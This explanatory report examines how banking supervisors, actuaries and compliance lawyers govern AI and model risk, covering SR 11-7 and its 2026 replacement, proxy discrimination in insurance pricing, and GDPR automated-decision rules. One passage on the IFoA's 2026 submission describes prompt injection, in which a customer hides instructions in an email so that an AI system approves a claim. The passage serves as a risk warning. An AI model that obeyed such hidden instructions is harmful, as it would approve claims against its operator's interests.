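Suppose the bank's collections department uses a chatbot to draft letters to customers who have fallen behind. To back-test it, the bank would need to compare the chatbot's predictions with what later happened, and there is no obvious outcome to use. The underlying language model calculates probabilities only for the next piece of text. A validator could check these against real documents, which would measure how well the model predicts writing but not whether a letter is true. The bank could count how many customers pay after receiving a letter, but that depends on their finances and would favor the most frightening drafts.

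The bank could instead have staff read a sample of the letters. If 9 of 300 misstate the amount owed, the error rate is 3%, with a standard error of about one point. This is useful evidence, but it differs from a back-test because the chatbot did not forecast an error rate. The bank has to decide what rate it will tolerate and which errors count. A letter can state the right amount and still threaten a customer unlawfully. The figure applies only to these letters, because testing the chatbot for one intended purpose reveals little about its other uses.

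A drafted letter is not a quantitative estimate under the 2011 definition, so only the guidance's footnote about rigorous control would have applied to the chatbot.

### From statistics to machine learning

For most of the period, supervisors were dealing with machine learning that produced estimates, and a model risk approach suited these systems much better. In March 2021 five American financial regulators asked firms how they managed the risks of AI, including machine learning, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Britain's PRA made model risk the subject of its 2023 principles for banks.

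*Humans keeping AI in check* (Prenio and Yong, 2021) explains why supervisors thought they could extend their existing rules to AI. Prenio and Yong wrote it for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They compared AI policy documents from nine jurisdictions and international bodies, and interviewed four financial authorities. The documents converged on five principles: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Prenio and Yong found that existing standards for banks and insurers already covered most of what these principles required. Banks already had to validate models, document them, and make boards and senior managers responsible for them.

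Fairness was the main gap. Insurance standards required firms to treat customers fairly, but international banking standards concentrated on keeping banks sound. The AI documents mostly called on firms to avoid discriminatory results, without defining a fair result. Consumer protection laws covered discrimination in only some countries. A validator could therefore confirm that a credit model predicted defaults accurately without checking whether it rejected more applicants from one ethnic group than from another.

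Prenio and Yong also noticed a change in how authorities regarded human intervention. Under the rules for traditional models, banks track human overrides as a possible sign of trouble. In the AI documents, intervention was closer to a necessity, because a bank can hold a person accountable. The two views conflict when an employee often corrects a model. A validator following the 2011 guidance would suspect the model, while someone reading the AI principles might conclude that the safeguard was working. Both could be right, and the bank would have to check whether the corrections improved the results.

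Their conclusion that existing rules largely cover AI rests on comparing one set of principles with another. Both include "validate the model", but the comparison cannot show whether validators have a method that works on a given machine-learning model.

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) updated this work in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. It again found that the risks were largely familiar and that few financial authorities had written rules specifically for AI. Banks and insurers were experimenting with generative AI to make employees more productive, but used it relatively little with customers or in high-risk work. This time the paper listed areas in which supervisors might need to clarify or change their rules, including staff expertise, data and outside suppliers. Under model risk, the concern was that firms could not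 explain their models.

### Why explainability became the main worry

Machine learning made every part of validation harder, especially evaluating conceptual soundness. The 2011 guidance assumed that a model's builders started from a theory, chose variables to fit it, and could defend each choice. But the builders of a machine-learning model may have no theory of why a given combination of facts predicts default.

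A bank might once have accepted loan applications by post, nearly all of them from long-standing customers of one rural branch, and nearly all of those borrowers repaid. A model trained on these records may treat a postal application as a sign of safety. In a traditional regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight, a validator would see a large weight beside "applied by post" and ask why. In a model that combines hundreds of facts through thousands of branching rules, no single number would reveal this reliance on postal applications. The model would keep passing back-tests until the bank advertised postal loans nationwide and strangers began to apply.

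With outcomes analysis, a bank finds such a fault only after it has lent the money, whereas an explanation may reveal it beforehand. This is the best safety argument for explainability, and it is strongest for loans that take years to default.

Supervisors and customers also have reasons to want explanations. Prenio and Yong found that authorities used "transparency" for three things they expected of firms: showing how an algorithm reached a result, keeping records that an auditor can follow, and telling customers which data affected a decision so that they can contest it. A validator needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants, while a rejected applicant needs to know what counted against her.

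A bank can explain a model's decisions in two broad ways. It can choose a model simple enough to read directly, a property researchers call interpretability, or it can keep a complex model and build a simpler one that imitates it, then read the imitation. The second method keeps any accuracy that the complexity brings, but the imitation can be wrong. If it agrees with the original on 95% of 10,000 applications, it gives 500 applicants an explanation of a decision that the bank's model did not make. Crisanto and colleagues therefore suggested that supervisors tell banks which qualities to look for in an explainability technique and how to judge whether it works.

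Explainability can be given too much weight. Loan officers also misjudge people and give poor reasons for it, and Prenio and Yong acknowledged that human modelling suffers from bias and error. An explanation does not show whether a decision was right. A bank might learn exactly why its model rejects more applicants from one district and still need a standard of fairness to decide whether to change it.

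### Many banks, one model

Each bank validates only the models it uses. The agencies asked each bank to consider its models together, since several might share the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time, but a bank cannot do this for its competitors' models.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, examined the wider problem in 2017 and again in 2024. It worried that many firms would use similar models and depend on the same few suppliers, and that nobody would understand the models well enough to notice.

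When banks use similar models, their errors are less likely to cancel out. Suppose ten banks of equal size each have a model that typically misjudges the default rate by one percentage point in either direction. If the models err independently, some banks' overestimates offset others' underestimates, and the error for the whole system is typically about 1/√10, or 0.3 points. If all ten banks buy the same model, the system's error is typically a full point. On $100 billion of loans, the unexpected loss would be about $0.3 billion in the first case and $1 billion in the second. Each bank's validators would see the same evidence in both cases and could reasonably approve the model in both.

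The banks would also react together. If the shared model suddenly rated small shops as risky, all ten would cut lending to them in the same month, and shops that could have survived a cut from one bank might fail.

Shared suppliers create a separate danger, because an outage or cyberattack at one technology company could interrupt service at many banks, however accurate their models are. Opacity makes both problems harder to detect. Two banks may buy models from different suppliers and believe the models are independent, not knowing that both rely on the same signal in the data.

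Supervisors have few tools for this. According to Crisanto and colleagues, some jurisdictions have begun to oversee important technology suppliers directly, but the usual approach is still to rely on each bank to manage its own suppliers. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve and three other regulators proposed new American guidance on suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

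### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation but changed much of the rest.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex ones that apply statistical, economic or financial theories; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most fixed-rule software fall outside |
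| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and reputational damage | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |
| Independence of validators | Generally not the model's builders or users | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
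| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Under the new, narrower definition of model risk, harm to a customer counts only if it costs the bank money. Under the old one, a bank that treated applicants badly might at least have worried about its reputation, but the Federal Reserve had already dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, according to a note on its copy of *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

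The agencies also said they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The Federal Reserve Board had already confirmed in 2021 that such documents have weak legal force, so the greater change may be in tone. The 2011 text often says what banks "should" do, whereas the 2026 text mostly describes what "sound practice" involves.

In a passage on conceptual soundness, the agencies accepted that evaluating a model's theory may be less practical for some models than measuring its interpretability or comparing it with other models. This removes much of the difficulty of requiring a theory that machine learning does not have, and it makes explainability one of several acceptable kinds of evidence instead of the main concern.

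A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions such as sending a payment) from the guidance. The agencies' stated reason is that these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. For everything outside its scope, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

The exclusion had some justification. If the agencies had applied the 2011 procedures to the letter-drafting chatbot, validators would have had to complete an outcomes analysis for a system with no outcome variable, and the paperwork might have given false reassurance. The agencies had also taken 15 years to revise their guidance, which is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. An opinion article in American Banker described the footnote as an admission that no fixed framework could keep up, not as a sign that governance was unnecessary.

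But novelty is an odd reason to leave generative AI out of guidance on risk. In 2011 the agencies told banks that lacked the data to fully validate a model to document the gap, tell senior management and add other controls, particularly for new models. They could have given the same advice for generative AI. Another article in American Banker criticized the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out their own concerns about AI, especially agentic AI.

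The footnote also excludes models by technology, when the kind of output is the more natural criterion. Suppose a bank replaces its credit model with a large language model that reads each application and returns a chance of default, such as 4%. That estimate is quantitative, and a year later the bank will know who defaulted, so the back-test described above works. Yet the guidance covers the older model and not its replacement, even though the replacement is harder to explain. The agencies had a good reason to exclude chatbots that write letters, but by excluding all generative AI they also excluded cases that their methods could handle.

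### Since the exclusion

When the agencies issued the new guidance, the OCC promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". As of 9 July, the request was still only planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

By June regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering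 from an AI-related disruption. Supervisors may have turned to recovery plans because they are useful even to a bank that cannot say which model will fail.

State authorities, which supervise about 79% of American banks, also acted. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September for examiners inspecting AI. The same month, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) described attorneys general who wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

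The most substantial federal step came on 4 November, when the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", taken from a recent executive order, for everything previously called AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It creates no expectations for banks, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

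The OCC starts from the consequences of failure. It notes that a simple rule-following program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The April guidance treats complexity as part of what makes something a model and excludes most fixed-rule software. For systems that act, the new framework puts consequences ahead of complexity, and it is a better guide to the collections department's chatbot. A chatbot that drafts letters for an employee to approve would need light checks, while one that sends letters and changes repayment plans without approval would need much heavier ones.

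Validation remains, but in a looser form. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the scope, frequency and independence of validation may vary with a system's consequences, how quickly it changes, whether it gives consistent answers, and how much the bank relies on models that a supplier continuously updates. A bank may begin by documenting the system's intended and excluded uses, the data it can access and the actions it can take. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

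That last point requires a great deal of testing. If an agent that sends payments makes one disastrous error in every 10,000 payments, its average performance is excellent, and a bank that tested it on 1,000 payments would have about a 90% chance of seeing no error. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the bank would need to test about 30,000 payments, and it would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

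## Actuaries: AI as a technique under professional judgement

While banking supervisors rely on a validator to challenge a model's builder, actuaries rely more on the professional who uses the model. Actuarial documents describe AI as a more complex way of doing statistical work that actuaries have long done, and as safe to use when a qualified person understands it well enough, explains its limits to the client and takes responsibility for the advice.

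Motor insurance shows why AI looked familiar to actuaries. A pricing actuary traditionally starts with a base premium and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of the driver and the car. If the base is £400, the factor for drivers under 25 is 1.5 and the factor for sports cars is 1.2, a young driver of a sports car pays £400 × 1.5 × 1.2 = £720. The actuary estimates these factors from past claims, usually with a standard statistical method called a generalised linear model, and can read and defend each one. A machine-learning model uses the same facts and claims to estimate the same thing, an expected cost, but has no table of factors to read. In its *FCA* (2026) submission to a review of AI by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, the IFoA suggested that actuaries could be called "the original data scientists".

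### The IFoA's guidance, 2019–2024

The IFoA's first guide on the subject was *A Guide for Ethical Data Science* (2019), produced jointly with the Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians. The two bodies held four workshops with data science professionals in 2018 and settled on five themes: value to society, avoiding harm, competence, trustworthiness and accountability. They told practitioners that delegating a decision to a system "does not remove any of their individual responsibilities", and encouraged them to consider simpler models, record how each model performed, and disclose the reasons for any gain in accuracy.

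Their list of harms was wider than the auditors' and bankers'. It covered harm to individuals as well as organisations, including financial loss, damage to privacy or psychological wellbeing, and exclusion from benefits or services. An actuary who followed it would treat a wrongly refused customer as harmed even if the refusal cost the insurer nothing.

In February 2021 the IFoA issued its own guide for members, with case studies. The current version applies the six principles of the *Actuaries' Code* to data science and AI. Under competence, for example, the IFoA suggests that members understand a model well enough to identify its material risks and seek help from other specialists. Under speaking up, members might tell users that a model's ethical risks are too great. The IFoA warns that the guide does not necessarily provide a defence against an allegation of misconduct, so members still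 have to use their own judgement.

As of mid-2023, the IFoA's *Regulatory Board Horizon Scanning Register* listed AI under "complex models", with ChatGPT as a new example of an existing problem, that members might not validate, understand or explain such models well enough. Staff rated the risk high, the same rating as climate change. They expected firms and clients to press actuaries for AI solutions, and noted that actuaries did not want to be left behind. They suggested a risk alert as a "holding pattern" during a longer review.

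In July 2023, Marshall (2023) warned the IFoA's Regulatory Board in *Data Science deep dive* that larger datasets could make bias worse, that complex models might breach rules on protected characteristics such as sex or race, and that existing checks on models might need review. Actuaries would also have more models to choose from. The IFoA had told members in a 2017 alert not to use a model solely to support an outcome they had already chosen. The temptation to do so is greater when an actuary can fit many models quickly, because one of them will probably support the price a sales director wants.

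The September 2023 risk alert was for all members, including those who only use AI's output. *Risk management and horizon scanning* (MacLeod and Marshall, 2023) reports that the alert urged members to use AI ethically and transparently, communicate clearly, exercise appropriate caution and consult existing guidance. It reminded actuaries of their duties but did not explain how to test a particular model. The American Academy of Actuaries promised members "balanced information and education" in its own alert.

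The longer review, *Actuaries using data science and artificial intelligence techniques* (Marshall, 2024), appeared in February 2024 and used case studies that members and their employers provided of their own work. Case studies can show the range of uses but not how often they go wrong, since firms have little reason to volunteer their failures. *Thematic Review Programme* (Marshall, 2024), a summary for the board, reported that AI was spreading into many traditional areas of actuarial work and that the new tools could change existing risks and create others. Actuaries often worked beside data scientists, and employers cared more about relevant skills than professional qualifications.

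That last finding matters for the profession's idea of safety, because the *Actuaries' Code* does not bind a data scientist who builds an insurer's pricing model but belongs to no professional body.

*Regulatory actions arising from AMS Data Science review findings* (MacLeod, 2024) proposed six steps, none of them a new binding rule. They included better education and a review of the voluntary guidance. In the IFoA's *Actuaries well-placed to assess opportunity and risk posed by data science* (2024), the board's chair, Neil Buckley, said any further action by the institute had to be balanced against the regulation already under way in many countries.

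The binding standard was TAS 100, the FRC's general technical standard for actuarial work, which requires models to be fit for purpose and subject to sufficient controls. In October 2024 the FRC revised its guidance on applying TAS 100 to AI, with examples covering bias, governance, stability, and understanding and communicating a model (FRC, 2024).

### Why deleting a trait does not remove its effect

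Actuaries have studied how models can treat people unfairly most thoroughly in pricing. Insurers are not allowed to use some facts about a customer to set prices, even if those facts predict claims. European law, for example, bars them from using gender. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) explains that deleting the forbidden fact from the data is not enough, because a model can infer it from permitted facts that correlate with it. Actuaries call this proxy discrimination.

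Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 drivers, half in Northside and half in Southside. Ethnic group A makes up 80% of drivers in Northside and 20% in Southside, and group B makes up the rest. Claims average £400 a year for group A and £600 for group B in both districts, perhaps because more of group B work night shifts and drive in the dark. The district itself has no effect on claims.

The insurer deletes ethnicity and trains a model on postcodes. In Northside the average claim is 0.8 × £400 + 0.2 × £600 = £440, and in Southside it is £560, so the insurer charges these amounts. Members of group A now pay £464 on average and members of group B pay £536, which reduces the gap from £200 to £72. A group A driver in Southside pays £560, which is £160 more than group A's average cost, because of the neighbours' ethnicity.

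More data makes this worse. If the insurer adds enough permitted facts to sort drivers into two clusters, each 95% from a different group, £162 of the £200 gap returns. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever reduces prediction errors. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes machine-learning models as "effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute through neutral features".

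Two natural checks would miss the problem. The model would pass a back-test because Northside claims do average £440. It would also pass a test in which the actuary changed a driver's recorded ethnicity and looked for a change in price, because ethnicity is not one of the model's inputs.

Actuarial researchers have a remedy. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out three prices. Let *x* stand for the permitted facts and *d* for the protected trait, and let μ(*x*, *d*) be the expected claims of someone with both. The best-estimate price is μ(*x*, *d*) itself, which uses the trait openly. The other two are averages over the possible values of the trait:

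- Unawareness price: Σ μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* | *x*)
- Discrimination-free price: Σ μ(*x*, *d*) × P\*(*d*)

The insurer gets the unawareness price by deleting the trait. Its weights, P(*d* | *x*), are the probabilities that a person with given permitted facts has each value of the trait, and these weights produce the proxy effect. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for everyone, usually each group's share of all customers. Here each group makes up half of all customers, so every driver in both districts pays £500.

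The method keeps price differences caused by the postcode itself. Suppose car theft adds £100 to everyone's expected claims in Southside. The discrimination-free prices are then £500 in Northside and £600 in Southside, a difference equal to the added theft claims. The unawareness prices are £440 and £660, so Southside drivers pay £220 more even though living there adds only £100 to their expected claims.

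To calculate μ(*x*, *d*), the insurer has to know the ethnicity of enough customers. An insurer that never collected this information cannot calculate the fair price or measure its own proxy effect, and customers may not want to provide it. The 2025 work on privatised attributes therefore combines fair pricing with statistical methods for data that are noisy or protected for privacy.

An insurer that holds data on a protected trait can test for proxies by training a second model to predict the trait from the permitted facts. An industry focus group of actuaries and other specialists, introduced to IFoA members in *From bias to black boxes* (du Preez and Galbraith, 2023), tried this on synthetic data about drivers. Its model predicted sex from ordinary facts, such as age and credit score, and readings from devices that record how people drive. Given a man and a woman chosen at random, the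 model would correctly identify which was which about 92% of the time. Because the data were synthetic, the result is weak evidence about real drivers, but it shows how much an insurer's "neutral" facts can reveal about a protected trait.

Removing the proxy effect does not settle what is fair. In the car theft example, group A pays £520 on average and group B pays £580, because more of group B live in areas where cars are stolen. Someone who defines fairness as equal average prices across groups (demographic parity) would still object. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* considers a discrimination-free model against the three most popular group fairness standards, calls the result puzzling, and asks actuaries for a broader discussion. The focus group left open whether the actuary, the profession, society or policymakers should define fairness. Actuaries can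 calculate the price under each definition, but their professional qualification gives them no special authority to choose one.

### When the model is accurate

The focus group did most of its work between February and June 2023 and returned to large language models at the end of the year. Besides discrimination, it considered individual pricing, the public interest, explainability, transparency, validation and governance, and a skills shortage. It thought most of these issues were familiar to actuaries and that AI made them larger and more complex.

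The bankers' approach would tend to miss the risk of individual pricing, because the harm comes from an accurate model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 homes. Ten are on low ground, each with a one-in-ten chance each year of a £20,000 flood, and the rest have no risk. If the insurer cannot tell the homes apart, it must charge each one £200 a year to cover expected claims. With a perfect model, it charges the ten low-lying homes £2,000 each and the others almost nothing. The insurer breaks even in both cases, but with the perfect model the people who need the cover may no longer be able to afford it.

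The focus group found this pattern in its synthetic motor insurance data. It sorted drivers into 207 risk groups using traditional rating factors, then into 2,085 using more detail, and finally priced 100,000 drivers individually using data on how they drove. Each step made predictions more accurate but premiums more volatile, with steep rises for some people. The group suggested starting from the broad groups, adjusting for the finer data, and considering a cap on the result. Whether to apply the cap is again a choice about how far some drivers should subsidise others.

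The group's main worries about large language models were plausible but false statements and the loss of private data. It also warned that a company's own version of a model inherits biases from the original, that the supplier may change the original, and that the same question can produce different answers. It had not found a good example of a complete governance framework for these models.

The group advised against using language models to calculate premiums and reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for claims, because the models of 2023 were poor with numbers. That advice soon became outdated, since a model can pass the sums to ordinary software, as the group noted. The actuary then has to check whether the model chose the right calculation.

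Despite this caution, 70% of respondents to the Government Actuary's Department survey for the FRC said their organisations used language models in some way, often for programming or summarising text. Some had tried the models and given up because they could not explain the errors.

*Generative AI for Actuaries* (2023), published in the Australian profession's magazine, Actuaries Digital, gave the standard professional advice that people who use these models need expertise in the subject and must stay "hyper-vigilant" for mistakes. This works for an actuary who asks for one summary of a regulation, but less well for one who asks for 400 summaries of claims files. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, which would remove much of the reason for using the model.

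### Signing for a supplier's model

Suppose an insurer buys a pricing score from a software company that keeps its data and code secret, and an actuary has to sign the report recommending the new prices. The actuary can still test the score by running 20,000 past policies through it and comparing the results with actual claims, which would show how accurate it is for different ages and regions. Changing one input at a time would reveal odd jumps in the score. The actuary could also keep the old table of factors and investigate every customer whose old and new prices differ by more than 30%.

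Once that work is done, the actuary can truthfully sign to say, "I tested this score on our customers for this purpose, these are the results, and I do not know how the supplier trained it." The signature does not cover customers unlike those in the test, or later versions of the score. Personal responsibility gives the actuary a strong reason to look for faults and gives the client someone to hold to account, but it provides no information about the parts the actuary cannot see.

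Having a more senior person sign may not help. The focus group pointed out that senior actuaries, who give final approval under traditional governance, may have the least experience with the new techniques.

Accountants have a stricter rule than actuaries, since an assurer who lacks evidence cannot issue a clean conclusion. The IFoA treats the amount of review as a judgement based on the purpose and scope of the advice, and tells actuaries to agree who is responsible for the data, assumptions, models and resulting advice. A 2019 IFoA alert requires members to give clients an appropriate level of information about the models they rely on. An actuary can therefore use a model they have only partly seen and disclose the gap. That flexibility is sensible when the model prices phone insurance, but harder to defend when it decides who can get health cover.

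The profession's later replies give actuaries a larger role and look beyond the individual actuary. In its evidence to Parliament in 2025, the IFoA argued that actuaries' critical thinking, ethics, judgement and understanding of models' limitations would be particularly important with AI. The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, educational material for actuaries worldwide, describes them as well placed to oversee "their principal's overall approach to AI", the principal being the client or employer. An actuary with that role could reject a supplier before the insurer signed a contract, rather than discover later that nobody can answer the necessary questions.

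In its 2026 submission the IFoA acknowledged that firms buying AI tools may not fully understand a tool's complexity, data and settings. It recommended robust contracts, particularly to stop suppliers harvesting a firm's data. On AI agents, it said that firms remain accountable for decisions whatever technology they use, and should design in oversight from the start. It gave the example of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. A customer might hide text in an email to get a claim approved. An actuary who had tested the system only on emails without hidden instructions could mistakenly sign in good faith.

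The IFoA also doubted that even the largest financial firms could build suitable language models themselves, and counted about five outside suppliers. With so few to choose from, an insurer has limited power to demand their training data. The IFoA suggested that regulators might approve and monitor the models financial firms use, and that independent audits could look for hidden biases and risks to the whole system. These proposals imply that individual professionals, however careful, cannot deal with every risk from a shared supplier.

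In the same submission, the IFoA warned that replacing people with AI in too many areas could disrupt the training of future professionals and cause a loss of expertise. Actuaries can spot a strange price partly because they have spent years calculating ordinary ones. A firm that automates this work may save money for a decade before it runs short of people qualified to sign off on it.

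## Lawyers and compliance officers: AI as a source of legal duties

Compliance officers ask which legal duties apply to a model and whether the company could prove it met them, whereas actuaries ask whether a qualified person can defend the model's results. To a compliance officer, a risk is a duty that somebody might breach, and the consequences to avoid are fines, lawsuits and criminal charges.

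Compliance officers manage most duties in much the same way. To handle the minimum wage, an officer at a payroll company finds the rule, enters it in a register, makes the head of payroll responsible for it, trains the clerks to apply it, and keeps proof such as training records and monthly checks to show inspectors. When the company buys an AI system, the officer lists the laws that apply to it and repeats these steps for each one.

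This approach covers people whom the auditors' definition of risk tends to leave out. Many laws protect people outside the company, so it has to consider job applicants or rejected customers even if treating them badly would not lose it any business. But a harm enters the register only if a law already addresses it.

### Data protection as the first template

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to organisations that handle personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data must comply and be able to show that it does. Most scoring models use personal data, so privacy officers were dealing with AI systems before any general law on AI existed.

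Suppose a firm in the EU advertises trainee jobs and receives 5,000 applications. Its software gives each one a score from 0 to 100. The firm rejects the 3,000 that score below 60, and recruiters read the rest.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A firm that rejects job applicants automatically might ask a recruiter to confirm the rejections, so that the process is no longer solely automated. A recruiter who confirms 3,000 rejections in four hours, however, spends less than five seconds on each. European data protection authorities wrote in guidance finalised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to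 change the decision.

The software's supplier may have duties too. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse credit. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers.

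If Article 22 applies, the firm needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. The authorities accepted that automated shortlisting might be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but it is unclear whether this covers a firm with 5,000. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let rejected applicants ask for a person to intervene, give their view, and contest the decision, though these rights are of little use to an applicant who never suspects a mistake.

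Article 35 makes the firm examine the whole system before using it. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment when its use of data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article specifically includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. The assessment has at least four parts, which the firm might complete like this:

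1. Describe the processing and its purpose. The software reads application forms, compares them with those of past trainees, and scores applicants for interview.
2. Judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The firm needs qualifications and experience to choose trainees, but not photographs or dates of birth, so it removes them.
3. Assess the risks to applicants. The software may reject suitable people, for example because most past trainees came from three universities.
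4. Set out measures that reduce the risks and demonstrate compliance. Every month, recruiters will reread a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores.

The firm must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people concerned. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, it must consult the national data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

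Suppose the recruiters reread 200 of the 3,000 rejected applications and find 24 applicants they would have interviewed. That is 12%, which suggests that the software wrongly rejected about 360 of the 3,000. Allowing for chance in the sample, the number could be from about 220 to 500. The GDPR sets no acceptable error rate, so the firm has to choose one and give its reasons. The firm also writes the assessment itself and need not publish it. A regulator may ask for it later, but it isn't assurance in the accountants' sense until someone independent tests it against evidence.

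### Privacy officers take on AI

Privacy officers already had a register, an assessment form and some practice in questioning engineers about data, so many companies gave them the job of governing AI as well. The *Privacy and AI Governance Report*, published by their association, the IAPP, explored whether privacy teams could take responsibility for AI. It drew on workshops the IAPP held in July 2022 with 120 privacy officers, engineers, lawyers and product managers. The IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* found that more than half of the survey respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of their privacy programmes, and that more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

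The IAPP found that AI governance rose from ninth to second among privacy teams' strategic priorities between 2022 and 2023, and that 57% of privacy functions had taken on extra responsibility for it. Yet 56% of respondents worked in organisations that lacked an understanding of the benefits and risks of using AI, and 33% reported a lack of professional training and certification. The IAPP now offers individuals a certificate in AI governance, which can show that they have studied the subject but does not assess the safety of AI systems.

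In the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, 69% of surveyed chief privacy officers had added responsibility for AI governance. In its *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic* (2025), respondents most often named privacy (57%) and legal (55%) as functions that had or would have extra responsibility for AI governance, while 25% named audit or internal control. The IAPP draws respondents from its own professional community and sells training to it, so these figures may overstate the role of privacy teams.

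In a spring 2024 survey reported in IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report*, 67% of respondents whose privacy function led on AI governance were confident that they could comply with the EU's new AI Act, a significantly higher share than among other respondents. But the EU had not yet published the final Act, so nobody could have tested compliance with it. Privacy teams may have been well prepared, or they may have found the Act familiar because they read it as another data protection law.

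A privacy assessment is well suited to finding out whether a company may lawfully use someone's data, but not whether a chatbot gives correct advice. A company might never start one for a system that uses no personal data, such as a model that controls the temperature in a chemical plant. The IAPP acknowledged that AI brings unique risks that require several functions to work together.

### Lawyers' own use of AI

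Lawyers also had to work out how their professional duties applied when they used AI themselves. On 12 August 2019 the ABA passed Resolution 112, which urged courts and lawyers to address bias, explainability and transparency in automated decisions; the "ethical and beneficial usage" of AI; and the control and oversight of AI and its vendors (quoted in Sensei Enterprises' *The ABA Tackles Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, 2020). The resolution gave lawyers no instructions on how to handle any of these subjects. Patrick Law Group's *The ABA Speaks on AI* described it as asking lawyers to reflect on their "use (or non-use)" of AI, so the ABA, like the IIA, saw possible failings in using too little AI.

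In 2023 the ABA followed with Resolution 604, covered in ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence*. The resolution called on those who design and use AI to keep it under human control, accept responsibility for its consequences and document key decisions about it.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Regulators in several states issued guidance on generative AI, and the ABA's ethics committee published its own, Formal Opinion 512, on 29 July 2024, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* recounts.

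The committee applied existing rules of conduct. Under the duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Under confidentiality, they need a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Under supervision, managing lawyers must set clear policies and make sure staff follow them.

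The committee in effect treated AI much like a junior colleague or an outside contractor whose work the lawyer signs. This approach deals well with invented cases, since a lawyer can look up every citation, but less well with omissions. If a research tool leaves out a decision that undermines the client's argument, the lawyer can find the gap only by repeating some of the research.

### What American prosecutors ask

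When employees commit a crime on a company's behalf, American federal prosecutors consider the quality of its compliance programme before deciding whether to charge the company, how large a penalty to seek and what obligations to impose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists the questions prosecutors may ask. The department added questions about AI in September 2024 after consulting compliance executives, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

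Prosecutors start with three general questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company gives it enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. On AI, they may then ask:

- how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it manages AI risks together with its other business risks;
- what controls it has to check that AI is trustworthy and reliable and that people use it only for its intended purposes;
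- what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess AI;
- how it enforces accountability for AI and trains employees to use it;
- whether it tests AI in operation, and how quickly it can correct decisions that conflict with its values.

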